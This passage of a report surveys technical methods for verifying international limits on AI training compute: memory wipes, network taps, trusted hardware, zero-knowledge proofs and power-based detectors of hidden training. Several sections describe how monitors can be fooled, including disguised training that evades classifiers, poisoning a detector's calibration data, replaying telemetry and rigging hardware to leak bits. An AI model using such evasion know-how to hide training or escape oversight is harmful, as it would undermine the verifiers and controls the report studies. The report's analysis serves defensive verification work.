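A model has to be in memory to run, so the verifier can also check what the memory contains. In a memory challenge, the verifier picks an unpredictable location and gives the machine a deadline to return the data stored there. A correct answer in time is evidence that the data was on that machine.

The deadline works because memory close to the processor responds faster than anything else. According to Cankaya's overview, a server's main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds to respond, while fetching from another server's memory takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds and very fast solid-state disks take about 3,000 to 6,000. On a carefully tuned connection, response times vary randomly by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so in theory the difference should be detectable.

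To show that there is no room for a hidden model, the verifier fills the whole memory with random data and then challenges random locations. The data has to be random because the machine could otherwise compress it or regenerate it on demand. Suppose the operator secretly keeps a model with 10^10 parameters on an Nvidia H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 20 gigabytes, or 14% of the memory. Each challenge then has a 14% chance of hitting a location the model occupies, and 20 challenges have a 95% chance of hitting at least one.

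Filling the memory also erases its previous contents, so the procedure serves as a verified wipe. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes the first experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design, which used H200s. The firm estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, because disks are slow to write. Wiping a GB200 compute tray (one server in a rack) without its disks would take about 43 minutes.

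These times limit how often a verifier could practically wipe the machines. A weekly 24-hour wipe would take up 14% of the operator's capacity. A 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4% if done weekly and 3% if done daily. This difference is a strong argument for accelerator servers without local disks.

Regular wipes could limit a hidden training run even if the verifier never detected it. Suppose the verifier wiped every machine at a site each week and allowed the operator to reload only files that matched earlier commitments. A run on 100 hidden accelerators could reach at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of the cap, before it lost its weights. This assumes that the site has no secret storage and that the operator can't send the weights elsewhere between wipes.

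The accelerator can't do any declared work while random data fills its memory. Checking a machine while it runs its workload is harder. The verifier could challenge the weights of the declared model, which don't change during inference, and fill unused memory with random data. But much of the remaining memory contains users' conversations, which change with every token. Cankaya's open research problems include finding a general procedure that would let a machine continue mostly as normal.

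He also says he knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in another's. Most earlier systems put the probe much closer. In SAGE, as he summarises it, a checksum program occupies all the processing units and registers of a GPU, so the data must be in the GPU's main memory. A protected program on the same server's processor measures the response time. SAGE therefore depends on Intel's SGX, an older TEE whose protections researchers have broken several times.

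A similar timed test checks for spare computing power instead of spare memory. The verifier sends a calculation large enough to occupy the whole accelerator, and a late answer suggests that something else was running. Like a wipe, this test has the drawback of interrupting declared work.

In 2025, Petrie proposed a more permanent solution, a small additional chip (a chiplet) built into an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory to monitor the data going in and out. Manufacturers would have to add it to new accelerators, so it couldn't monitor those already installed.

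### Taps at the boundary of a cluster

All these methods try to establish what happens inside the machines, while a tap at the boundary records what goes in and comes out. If the verifier can match all outgoing traffic to declared work, an undeclared workload may still have run, but its results stayed inside. Cankaya and colleagues state that their design prevents the operator from getting the results out but doesn't directly prevent the hidden work.

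The Secure Gateway Device intercepts a data centre's north-south traffic, which enters or leaves the building. Traffic between machines inside the building is called east-west traffic. In the main version of the design, the device sits just behind the gateway that decrypts incoming requests, so it handles readable text. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted data and the operator stores the keys for later checks.

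The gateway standardises the technical fields and timing of packets. Some of those fields have to be random for security reasons, so each side supplies a random number generator. Both sides commit to their numbers before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The gateway then hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter in that fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only the hashes are being sent.

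The verifier receives a stream of hashes and records when each one arrives. It receives no text, and a hash doesn't reveal whether it covers an answer to a customer or part of a file. The operator may add labels, such as "these hashes are one reply", and a later check can determine whether the labels are true.

The operator and the verifier have to agree on how many packets each hash covers. In an example from the paper, a hash covers 150 packets with one token in each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave the building one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator must supply both prompts and both answers to a secure checking facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets exactly and hashes them again. One hash per packet would keep each check small but produce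 a huge number of hashes, while one hash per month would take a month of work to check.

Very short groups would also endanger privacy, because the verifier could guess the text and compare hashes. With a typical vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the verifier could easily recover a single token in a predictable format from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for about every 100 packets.

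The scale seems manageable in theory. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token leaves separately with 200 bytes of formatting, for a total of 40 gigabytes a second. They estimate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could hash that much data with 13% of its circuits. In the worst case, with a hash for every packet, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Grouping 100 packets per hash would reduce this to 2 petabytes. The operator would store up to 1,260 petabytes of its own traffic on disks costing about €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

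*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that tapping north-south traffic would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate assumes that other traffic crossing the boundary, such as administrator logins, software updates and file transfers, is at most about 100 times the volume of customers' requests and answers. This other traffic also has to be explainable, because file transfers are the easiest way to remove a finished model. Cankaya's overview asks engineers how far it is feasible to require that incoming traffic explain everything that leaves.

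Some of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic, and other researchers have built equipment that standardises packets at 100 gigabits per second. But those systems have a single owner, and the proposed system has to work for two parties that distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation, written in Python, handled only about 39 megabits per second, and they state that "empirical validation of the setup is still required". They propose starting with one server for the model, one gateway and one server for the checks.

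Some information will get past any boundary, so a realistic design tries to keep the amount too small to be useful. The design also requires guards, inspectors and sensors to keep every other route out of the building closed. If the operator had one unmonitored cable, the hashes could accurately record all the monitored traffic and still miss undeclared traffic sent over that cable.

### Small boundaries for serving, large ones for training

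The machines that run a model exchange large amounts of data with each other when answering requests, but only text has to pass between them and the users. Cankaya's overview therefore suggests a separate boundary around each pod of a few hundred accelerators. With 200 accelerators per pod, the invented operator would have 50 boundaries. If each accelerator produced 1,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token, each boundary would carry about 320 megabits per second.

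Training is harder to divide up because the accelerators normally combine their changes to the model after every step. For the model with 10^11 parameters discussed earlier, each pod would need about 2,700 gigabits per second in each direction, more than 8,000 times its text traffic. The verifier can either put one boundary around the entire training cluster or build taps that handle this traffic.

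A large boundary gives the verifier less information. If 10,000 accelerators train a declared model inside one boundary, 100 of them can train a second model without sending anything across the boundary. A tap at the edge might detect the second model when the operator tried to move it out, but not before. Small boundaries limit which machines can work together without sending traffic past a tap, so the verifier learns more from the same kind of tap.

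Even a small boundary can contain a forbidden run. A pod of 200 accelerators running at peak speed reaches the cap in 58 days without help from any other pod. The verifier would still have to stop the finished weights from leaving, or wipe the pod's memory often enough to keep the run from finishing.

Taps on the east-west network could show more of what happens inside a large boundary. They would capture training data and saved models on the storage network, and intermediate results of the computation on the network between accelerators. Cankaya estimates the cost at 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's cost, and expects verifiers to sample this traffic because there is too much to record in full. Taps between racks would also miss traffic that stays within one rack, where many connections use copper cables. A simple splitter works on optical fibre but not on copper, and Cankaya expects that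 preparing to manufacture suitable copper taps would take at least a year.

### Accelerators outside the declared sites

None of this equipment helps if the operator has accelerators in a building the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this is where verification will fail first. They divide the task into stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding existing chips that are already hidden. Their argument is about what happens as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls, for example because training methods improve:

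1. Monitoring of known accelerators works chip by chip, so it remains possible when the relevant facility is smaller.
2. New chips come from very few factories, so inspectors can track them from the start.
3. The signs that reveal a hidden facility fade as the facility shrinks.

The first evidence for the third premise comes from satellite images. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the entire facility fits in a 12-metre container. Small facilities are also hard to identify from electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses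 use about as much power as the smallest of these.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to show where detection becomes impossible, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also involved facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

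Sales records can account for more chips than satellite images can. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million. Far fewer chips have been traced to a building. The facilities Epoch AI has located hold only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities. A million H100s could together reach the cap in 17 minutes, so these figures place only a very loose limit on U.

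The second premise looks sound for now. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make their high-bandwidth memory, and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Tracking chips from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing, except through small thefts, which matter when 32 accelerators are enough. It can't locate chips that have already been sold.

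Their first premise is the weakest. They treat control of known facilities as technically solvable partly because inspectors could always cut the power. That is true, but a treaty that allows useful work has to rely on accounting, which gets harder as the cap falls. At a cap of 10^23 FLOP, the verifier could leave only 0.03% of the hypothetical operator's yearly capacity unexplained, instead of 0.3%. Known sites might therefore become unverifiable before hidden ones do, unless the verifier is prepared to shut them down.

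How much hidden facilities matter depends on the compute cap. A secret site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak. It would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two of the four treaty proposals with thresholds in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey. Satellites and sales records might be nearly enough to verify such a limit, provided that several hidden sites didn't train together.

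At the hypothetical operator's cap of 10^24, the same site would finish a forbidden run in under three days. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with at least the power of 16 H100s. A cluster at that threshold would take about two years to reach the cap at peak speed. The sites that satellites reliably find are more than 600 times larger, so a verifier would have to rely on purchase records, informants and whistleblowers to find such a cluster, and small facilities employ few people who could report them.

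## Verification between parties that distrust each other's hardware

So far, this report has assumed that the hardware behind the taps, meters and signed reports works as its makers describe. But a state would suspect any device that its rival had supplied.

### Two opposite fears

A monitor supplied by the prover might be rigged to skip certain traffic, or to keep sending plausible hashes while the accelerators do something else. If the verifier supplies it, the prover has to worry about theft, because a monitor that can check a workload in detail handles model weights, source code and customers' conversations. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, so buying the monitor from a private firm in either country doesn't help.

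The verifier and the prover can tolerate very different amounts of leakage. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* accepts that a prover might secretly exchange a few kilobits per second with its own accelerators, for example by radio or through the power lines. At 5 kilobits per second, extracting a 200-gigabyte model would take ten years, but the same leak could carry about 290 tokens a second, enough for a small hidden service. The prover can't accept a similar leak from a machine that the verifier controls and that processes the prover's plaintext, where, according to Cankaya, fewer than ten leaked bits could matter.

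### Why a chip is hard to trust

An attestation report is only as reliable as the key that signed it. AMD, Intel and Nvidia generate or certify these keys, and on Nvidia's H100 the key goes into the chip at the factory, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a valid report for any software without having the chip. The hypothetical operator could then present 1,250 valid reports, one for each server, while the servers ran an unlisted model. All three manufacturers are American, so China would have to trust companies that answer to the US government.

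People with physical access to the hardware have also defeated current TEEs, and in a treaty the prover would have that access for years. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. A fingerprint can identify a chip but not the software running on it.

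Even with sound keys, the chip may not match its published description. Cankaya cites researchers who built a backdoor by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The change adds no circuits and doesn't alter the layout, so it is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A tap on an optical fibre looks simple but has the same weakness, because it needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya says that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them.

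### What open designs would change

OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square publish open designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use such designs. Anyone can search an open design for a backdoor, but the factory may have made a different chip. Baker and colleagues describe checking a scan of a finished chip against the code for its design as an open problem.

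Suppose both sides could do this reliably. The hypothetical operator has 10,000 monitor chips, one for each accelerator, and the two sides take apart a random sample, which destroys the chips. Since 32 accelerators at peak speed can reach the compute cap in a year, the operator needs to rig only 32 monitors. Destroying 300 chips would give a 62% chance of finding at least one rigged monitor. A 95% chance would require destroying about 900, and a backdoor made with dopants could still escape the scan.

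An open design doesn't settle who controls the keys either. Gloria Z suggests using keys from several parties so that no single vendor could forge a report. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from random variations in its silicon, so nobody has to install a key. Somebody would still have to honestly record which identities belong to genuine chips.

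### Building on commercial TEEs

Gloria Z would nevertheless start with the TEEs already on sale. Private inference has paying customers, so AI companies and chip makers have a financial reason to fix bugs, support larger models and let outsiders inspect their code. An auditor could add governance checks to the checks that customers' devices already make, instead of persuading companies to install something new.

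This is the only one of the four main approaches with products in service, but nobody has set a date for when they will be good enough for a treaty. Gloria Z thinks software bugs and outdated firmware have known remedies, and open chip designs mainly need effort and support from industry. The two problems without a settled solution are completeness and the vendors' control of the keys.

The main objection is that customers don't pay for protection against a hostile state. A company can win business by protecting data from a cloud provider's staff, but it gains little by also defending against a government that owns the building and has influence over the chip maker. Gloria Z also raises this objection, and expects an attacker to look first for routine neglect, such as key revocations that nobody acts on. Cost could be another problem, since Baker and colleagues warn that insecure accelerators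 might have to be replaced.

### Designing new secure hardware

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed device designed from the start for parties that distrust each other. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* called for a fully open-source mechanism that every party could audit and that could resist tampering by states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it.

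The guarantee processors could count the computation in a training run, record hashes of the training data, and help prove that certain operations did not take place. They could also enforce rules, such as the compute cap, by stopping the accelerators just before 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues want safeguards on any mechanism with that power, such as requiring several parties to approve each use.

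*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, describes versions of these guarantees built into new accelerators and versions that engineers could retrofit. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a public research programme on verification hardware, modelled on the US defence research agency DARPA. It argues that the technology would also protect intellectual property and make AI chip exports safer.

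Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install. They expect FlexHEGs to take longer because states would have to agree on the design. Although they are promoting a rival approach, new AI hardware normally takes years, so a much faster schedule for built-in FlexHEGs seems unlikely. A retrofitted version could presumably arrive sooner.

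Cankaya's objection, more basic than the delay, is that both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, and publishing its design doesn't prove that each of 10,000 finished units matches it. He recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose processors or accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Others doubt the enforcement function in particular, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes earlier work that calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

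### Comparing separately trusted machines

Some earlier proposals relied on a computer that both sides trust. Yonadav Shavit suggested a neutral cluster for checking training records, and Baker and colleagues discuss small clusters that both sides would guard. In Cankaya's 2026 architecture, each side has to trust only its own machines. Both sides' machines receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their answers match.

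The parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components and physical barriers. A fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together so that light from one enters both. It contains no logic that could hide a backdoor, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory without warning. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya describes the root of trust as being "in physics" because the prover can observe every bit sent to the verifier.

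Suppose that the verifier wants to check one hash that a tap recorded in March, covering 100 packets of answers to customers. The check would proceed as follows:

1. The verifier sends the hash into an isolated room inside the prover's data centre. The message travels along a one-way fibre, with only a laser at the verifier's end and only a light detector in the room. The prover uses splitters to watch for any signal coming back.
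2. The prover supplies the original traffic, its own description of the contents, and the details needed for an exact rerun, such as the batch size.
3. Splitters copy this data to at least three small clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. Each has its own supply chain, hardware and software.
4. Each cluster hashes the traffic. If the result differs from the hash recorded in March, the prover has failed the check. If it matches, the cluster reassembles the packets into prompts and answers.
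5. Each cluster reruns the declared model on the prompts and compares the results with the recorded answers. It also checks that the model is on the approved list, and applies any other tests the two sides have agreed.
6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they all agree, a minimal message leaves the room. It might repeat only the hash the verifier asked about, meaning that the check found no problem, or list the hashes of suspicious data.
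7. A device belonging to the prover converts the message from light to an electrical signal and back again, then sends it on at a random time or in a batch. This removes anything hidden in the timing or the light itself. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's cluster, which confirms that the prover hasn't altered the message.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an executor, which can be an ordinary accelerator, and an instructor, a much simpler machine that makes the security decisions. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the result the prover claimed, so a rigged executor can't match that result without doing the computation. If the executor needs the recorded answer for a faster rerun, the instructor can withhold the model's intermediate values and compare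 those instead.

The closest working precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, in which a small device checks everything an untrusted processor tries to send out, redoing the processor's arithmetic where necessary. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype from only 3,543 lines of hardware code. But TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts the checking device, so it doesn't test the comparison between rivals.

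*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that also does not require trusting the other side's hardware. The verifier records commitments to all encrypted traffic. It later chooses an output at random and asks the prover to show that a permitted computation would probably have produced it. This limits how much information from undeclared work the outputs can contain.

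### Trusting the room

Cankaya's architecture reduces the need to trust chips but greatly increases the need to secure a building. A single unmonitored route out of the room holding the equipment could carry the prover's secrets to the verifier. Cankaya doesn't expect that seals or sensors will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state, so people or cameras would have to watch the equipment whenever it was in use. The room may need only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a data centre would be to the same standard. But if confidential data must never leave a site, each site needs its own room, and every additional room is another place where data could leak.

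Cankaya's rule that the clusters must agree also lets either side block a verdict. If the prover's cluster gives a different result whenever the others find a breach, no verdict is released. The disagreement triggers an investigation, but it looks like a malfunction rather than proof of a breach. Requiring only two of the three clusters to agree would prevent this, but whenever the prover's and verifier's clusters disagreed, the verdict would depend on the third party's cluster.

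If the two sides tolerated one fault a week, a cluster rigged to signal through deliberate faults could leak 52 bits a year. That would be too little to steal a model but enough to answer 52 yes-or-no questions about a customer.

### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, because detailed radiation measurements could reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a closed system that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed.

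Cankaya describes two precedents for analysing secret data in isolation and releasing a minimal answer. CIVET analysed radiation data with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect fully. TRIS used custom hardware for one specific operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

The electronics proved much harder. Cankaya says that in about three decades of work, researchers have failed to build mutually trusted systems more complex than extremely minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

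This history counts against FlexHEGs, because a guarantee processor would be far more complex than the hardware in TRIS. Supporters could reply that secure AI chips might attract much more investment than warhead inspection, which never had a commercial market. That investment would help with engineering, but wouldn't by itself provide the missing method of proof.

The record also gives only limited support to Cankaya's design. A nuclear barrier analyses one kind of measurement with a fixed program, whereas his clusters would rerun models with billions of weights, using software that changes as the rules and the prover's systems change. CIVET also relied on a single machine that both sides had inspected, so it provides little evidence about whether comparing several separately trusted machines would work.

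### Relying on cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the isolated room, because no machine controlled by the verifier would handle the prover's data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that such proofs could become efficient enough for training, and propose to avoid most of the usual cost by checking samples:

1. Before training, the prover commits to the training data, the model's structure and its initial weights.
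2. During training, the prover commits to six intermediate results from each layer at every step.
3. The verifier picks a step. The prover repeats it on its own GPUs and proves that a random sample of the operations agrees with the commitments.

Unlike most earlier proofs, these proofs would cover the rounded arithmetic the GPU actually performs and keep the model's structure secret. The prover could also prove periodically during the run that its total computation was still below the compute cap. It would have to store the weights from recent steps so that it could repeat those steps. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights from the last 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large cluster.

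Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also show why proofs alone aren't enough, since the prover makes all the commitments and could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened. They therefore require independent evidence from a network tap, or from a network card that attests its own software. The two sides again have to ask who made the tap or, if they use the card, who holds its keys.

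The design is also limited to the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover training across several sites, traffic between GPUs in the same server, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important to the most capable models. The design therefore wouldn't cover a run split between the invented operator's two sites.

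### Costs and readiness

The published cost figures measure different things. Cankaya's target for the added equipment is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If accelerators were the invented operator's only hardware cost, those limits would equal the price of 1,000 and 100 accelerators. MIRI estimates that the parts for preventing hidden communication would add less than 1% to the cluster's cost, but this comes from a three-week research sprint.

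Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2 to 10% of training cost, mostly because GPUs run more slowly when they must produce exactly repeatable results. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs. It also excludes a common way of dividing a model between the GPUs in one server, for which repeatable settings currently reduce communication speed by 64 to 89%. They propose custom software to avoid that loss.

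Cankaya presents deployment within weeks or months as a requirement for the design, not as a forecast. Splitters and one-way links are ordinary products that engineers could add to existing sites, but the instructors may need custom chips. The device that removes hidden signals from network traffic does not yet exist in a version with hardwired rules. Manufacturers also assemble and test the best power-line filters mostly by hand, in small numbers.

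Two companies are now testing parts of such systems. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with statistical reruns of model outputs on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These tests are especially useful because most of the designs have faced criticism only on paper.

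Amodo also tracks progress on the technology needed for rerun-based checks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the algorithms have advanced considerably, but Amodo grades several practical requirements as "not on track". These include the security of the rerun servers, assurance that engineers have installed the taps correctly, and physical security. Attack tests on the rerun system have not started. Cankaya's architecture depends on all of these.

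### Matching the hardware to the threat

Commercial TEEs are a reasonable choice for a company that rents accelerators, if it keeps up with security updates. The cloud provider usually has no influence over the chip maker and would lose customers if anyone caught it cheating.

TEEs combined with physical inspections may be enough for a national regulator, because the chip maker is usually a separate firm with its own reputation to protect. Verification is harder when the company being checked designs its own accelerators, as Google does, because it may then also control the attestation keys.

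Commercial TEEs don't protect adequately against a rival state. If rival states had to begin an agreement before better hardware was ready, it would depend heavily on guards and inspectors whom both sides accepted.

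## From computation to behaviour: what a workload is for

A verifier may have a trustworthy record of the numbers that went into an accelerator and the numbers that came out. But most rules are about activities, such as training a model, serving customers or committing fraud, so someone still has to work out which of these the computation was.

Meters outside the machine can help distinguish training from inference and can roughly bound a model's size. The verifier needs the weights or an exact rerun to establish that the model is on an approved list. A person or a program has to read the text to find out what people are using the model for.

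### Telling training from inference

During inference, a model only runs forwards, from input to output. Each training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it. Total energy alone can't distinguish training from inference, because an inference service that reads three times as much text uses about the same amount. Detectors therefore also look for patterns over time.

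*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to reliably distinguish training, inference and non-AI work as an unanswered question. Heim and colleagues had cited a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records from a supercomputer at MIT. But the users of that machine presumably had no reason to disguise their work.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be detected when somebody disguises it. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Of these runs, 421 were disguised training. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. If all 10,000 of the hypothetical operator's accelerators were serving customers,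 that error rate would mean about 300 false alarms at any moment.

For five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier. In the last round, the evader could examine the classifier, and up to 94% of its attempts succeeded. After retraining on similar disguises, the classifier caught 43 to 87% of training under a disguise it had not seen. It caught at least 99.6% when the training was spread over several GPUs. But all these figures assume that the readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that collects them, so without protected hardware the operator could replay old readings from customer service.

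In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then recorded training disguised in four ways, and tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training in three of the four cases.

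The exception mixed inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Detection ranged from 48 to 88%. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power while the weights change raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule for this disguise, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would detect a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

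Kimpson's detector learns only from permitted work, so an alarm indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero, and no alarm on declared work revealed the fault. An operator that slipped 90 seconds of training into the verifier's recording session could therefore keep the detector from catching a well-hidden run.

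Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recording and later run known training as a test. The test training must closely resemble what an operator might hide, because the blinded detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from such a meter. In these runs, thousands of accelerators calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With two or more readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

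Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated the method, by drastically varying the amount of work in each step. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. At those rates, a disguised run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model no better than an undisguised run of 2.7 to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the compute cap.

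However, the power data came entirely from a simulation, which included a model of inference that Kimpson and colleagues built. Other workloads with a regular rhythm also trigger the detector. The measured experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, and no state has tried to defeat any of these methods. Scher and Thiergart expected classification from power readings to be difficult against such an opponent, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code.

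### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from inference, even for a verifier with perfect instruments. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. If a developer generates eight attempts of equal length for each one it trains on, generation accounts for 16 of every 22 operations, or 73%.

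The developer can also put the two jobs on separate machines. The machines that write attempts never run a backward pass, so a detector that looks for one will correctly find nothing. Unlike machines that serve customers, they keep receiving new weights. For a model with 10^11 parameters, each full set is 200 gigabytes, which would stand out in the traffic between machines. A log of weight hashes would also show a new model after every update. An operator that trained only a small set of added weights would send much less data, but the hashes would still change if they covered those weights.

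Whoever drafts a compute cap has to decide whether generation counts toward the cap. If it doesn't, the hypothetical operator could use 9 × 10^23 FLOP for updates and another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for generating attempts, and still comply.

Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested reinforcement learning, but even simpler workloads can be misclassified. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's published detector, in the version they had strengthened against disguises, to his own recordings, it classified every window of declared prompt reading as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary between training and inference may become less useful for regulation as models gain more from extra computation during inference and the two workloads look more alike.

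### The size and identity of the model

Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so 10^24 FLOP could train a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens or one with 10^10 parameters on 17 trillion. Knowing a model's size is therefore not enough to determine whether its training exceeded the cap.

For a model in service, the verifier can calculate an upper limit on the number of parameters used per token. A server with eight of the invented operator's accelerators performs at most 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If a tap counts 8,000 tokens leaving the server each second, and each token takes two operations per parameter, the model uses at most 5 × 10^11 parameters per token. The real number is probably far smaller, since accelerators usually generate text at well below peak speed. The limit doesn't cover weights that a mixture-of-experts model stores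 but doesn't use for a given token.

More detailed measurements could reveal more about the model, but also secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Their detector worked almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, so a prover could reasonably ask for a slower probe.

Power readings are unlikely to show whether a particular model is on the approved list, because retraining a model not to refuse requests leaves its sequence of operations unchanged.

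Cankaya's example rules also cover the scaffold, meaning the instructions, tools and code around the model, because the same weights might be used to answer questions on a shop's website or to control a bank account. To check how the whole system behaved, the verifier needs a record of what the tools did as well as the model's text.

### Software that reads the records

Random sampling works well for detecting a large training run because the run takes up a noticeable share of the operator's capacity, but a banned use may involve very few requests. If the invented operator's accelerators each produce 1,000 tokens a second and an average answer has 500 tokens, the service gives about 1.7 billion answers a day. Suppose 1,000 of them help with a fraud. The verifier would have to read about 5 million random answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

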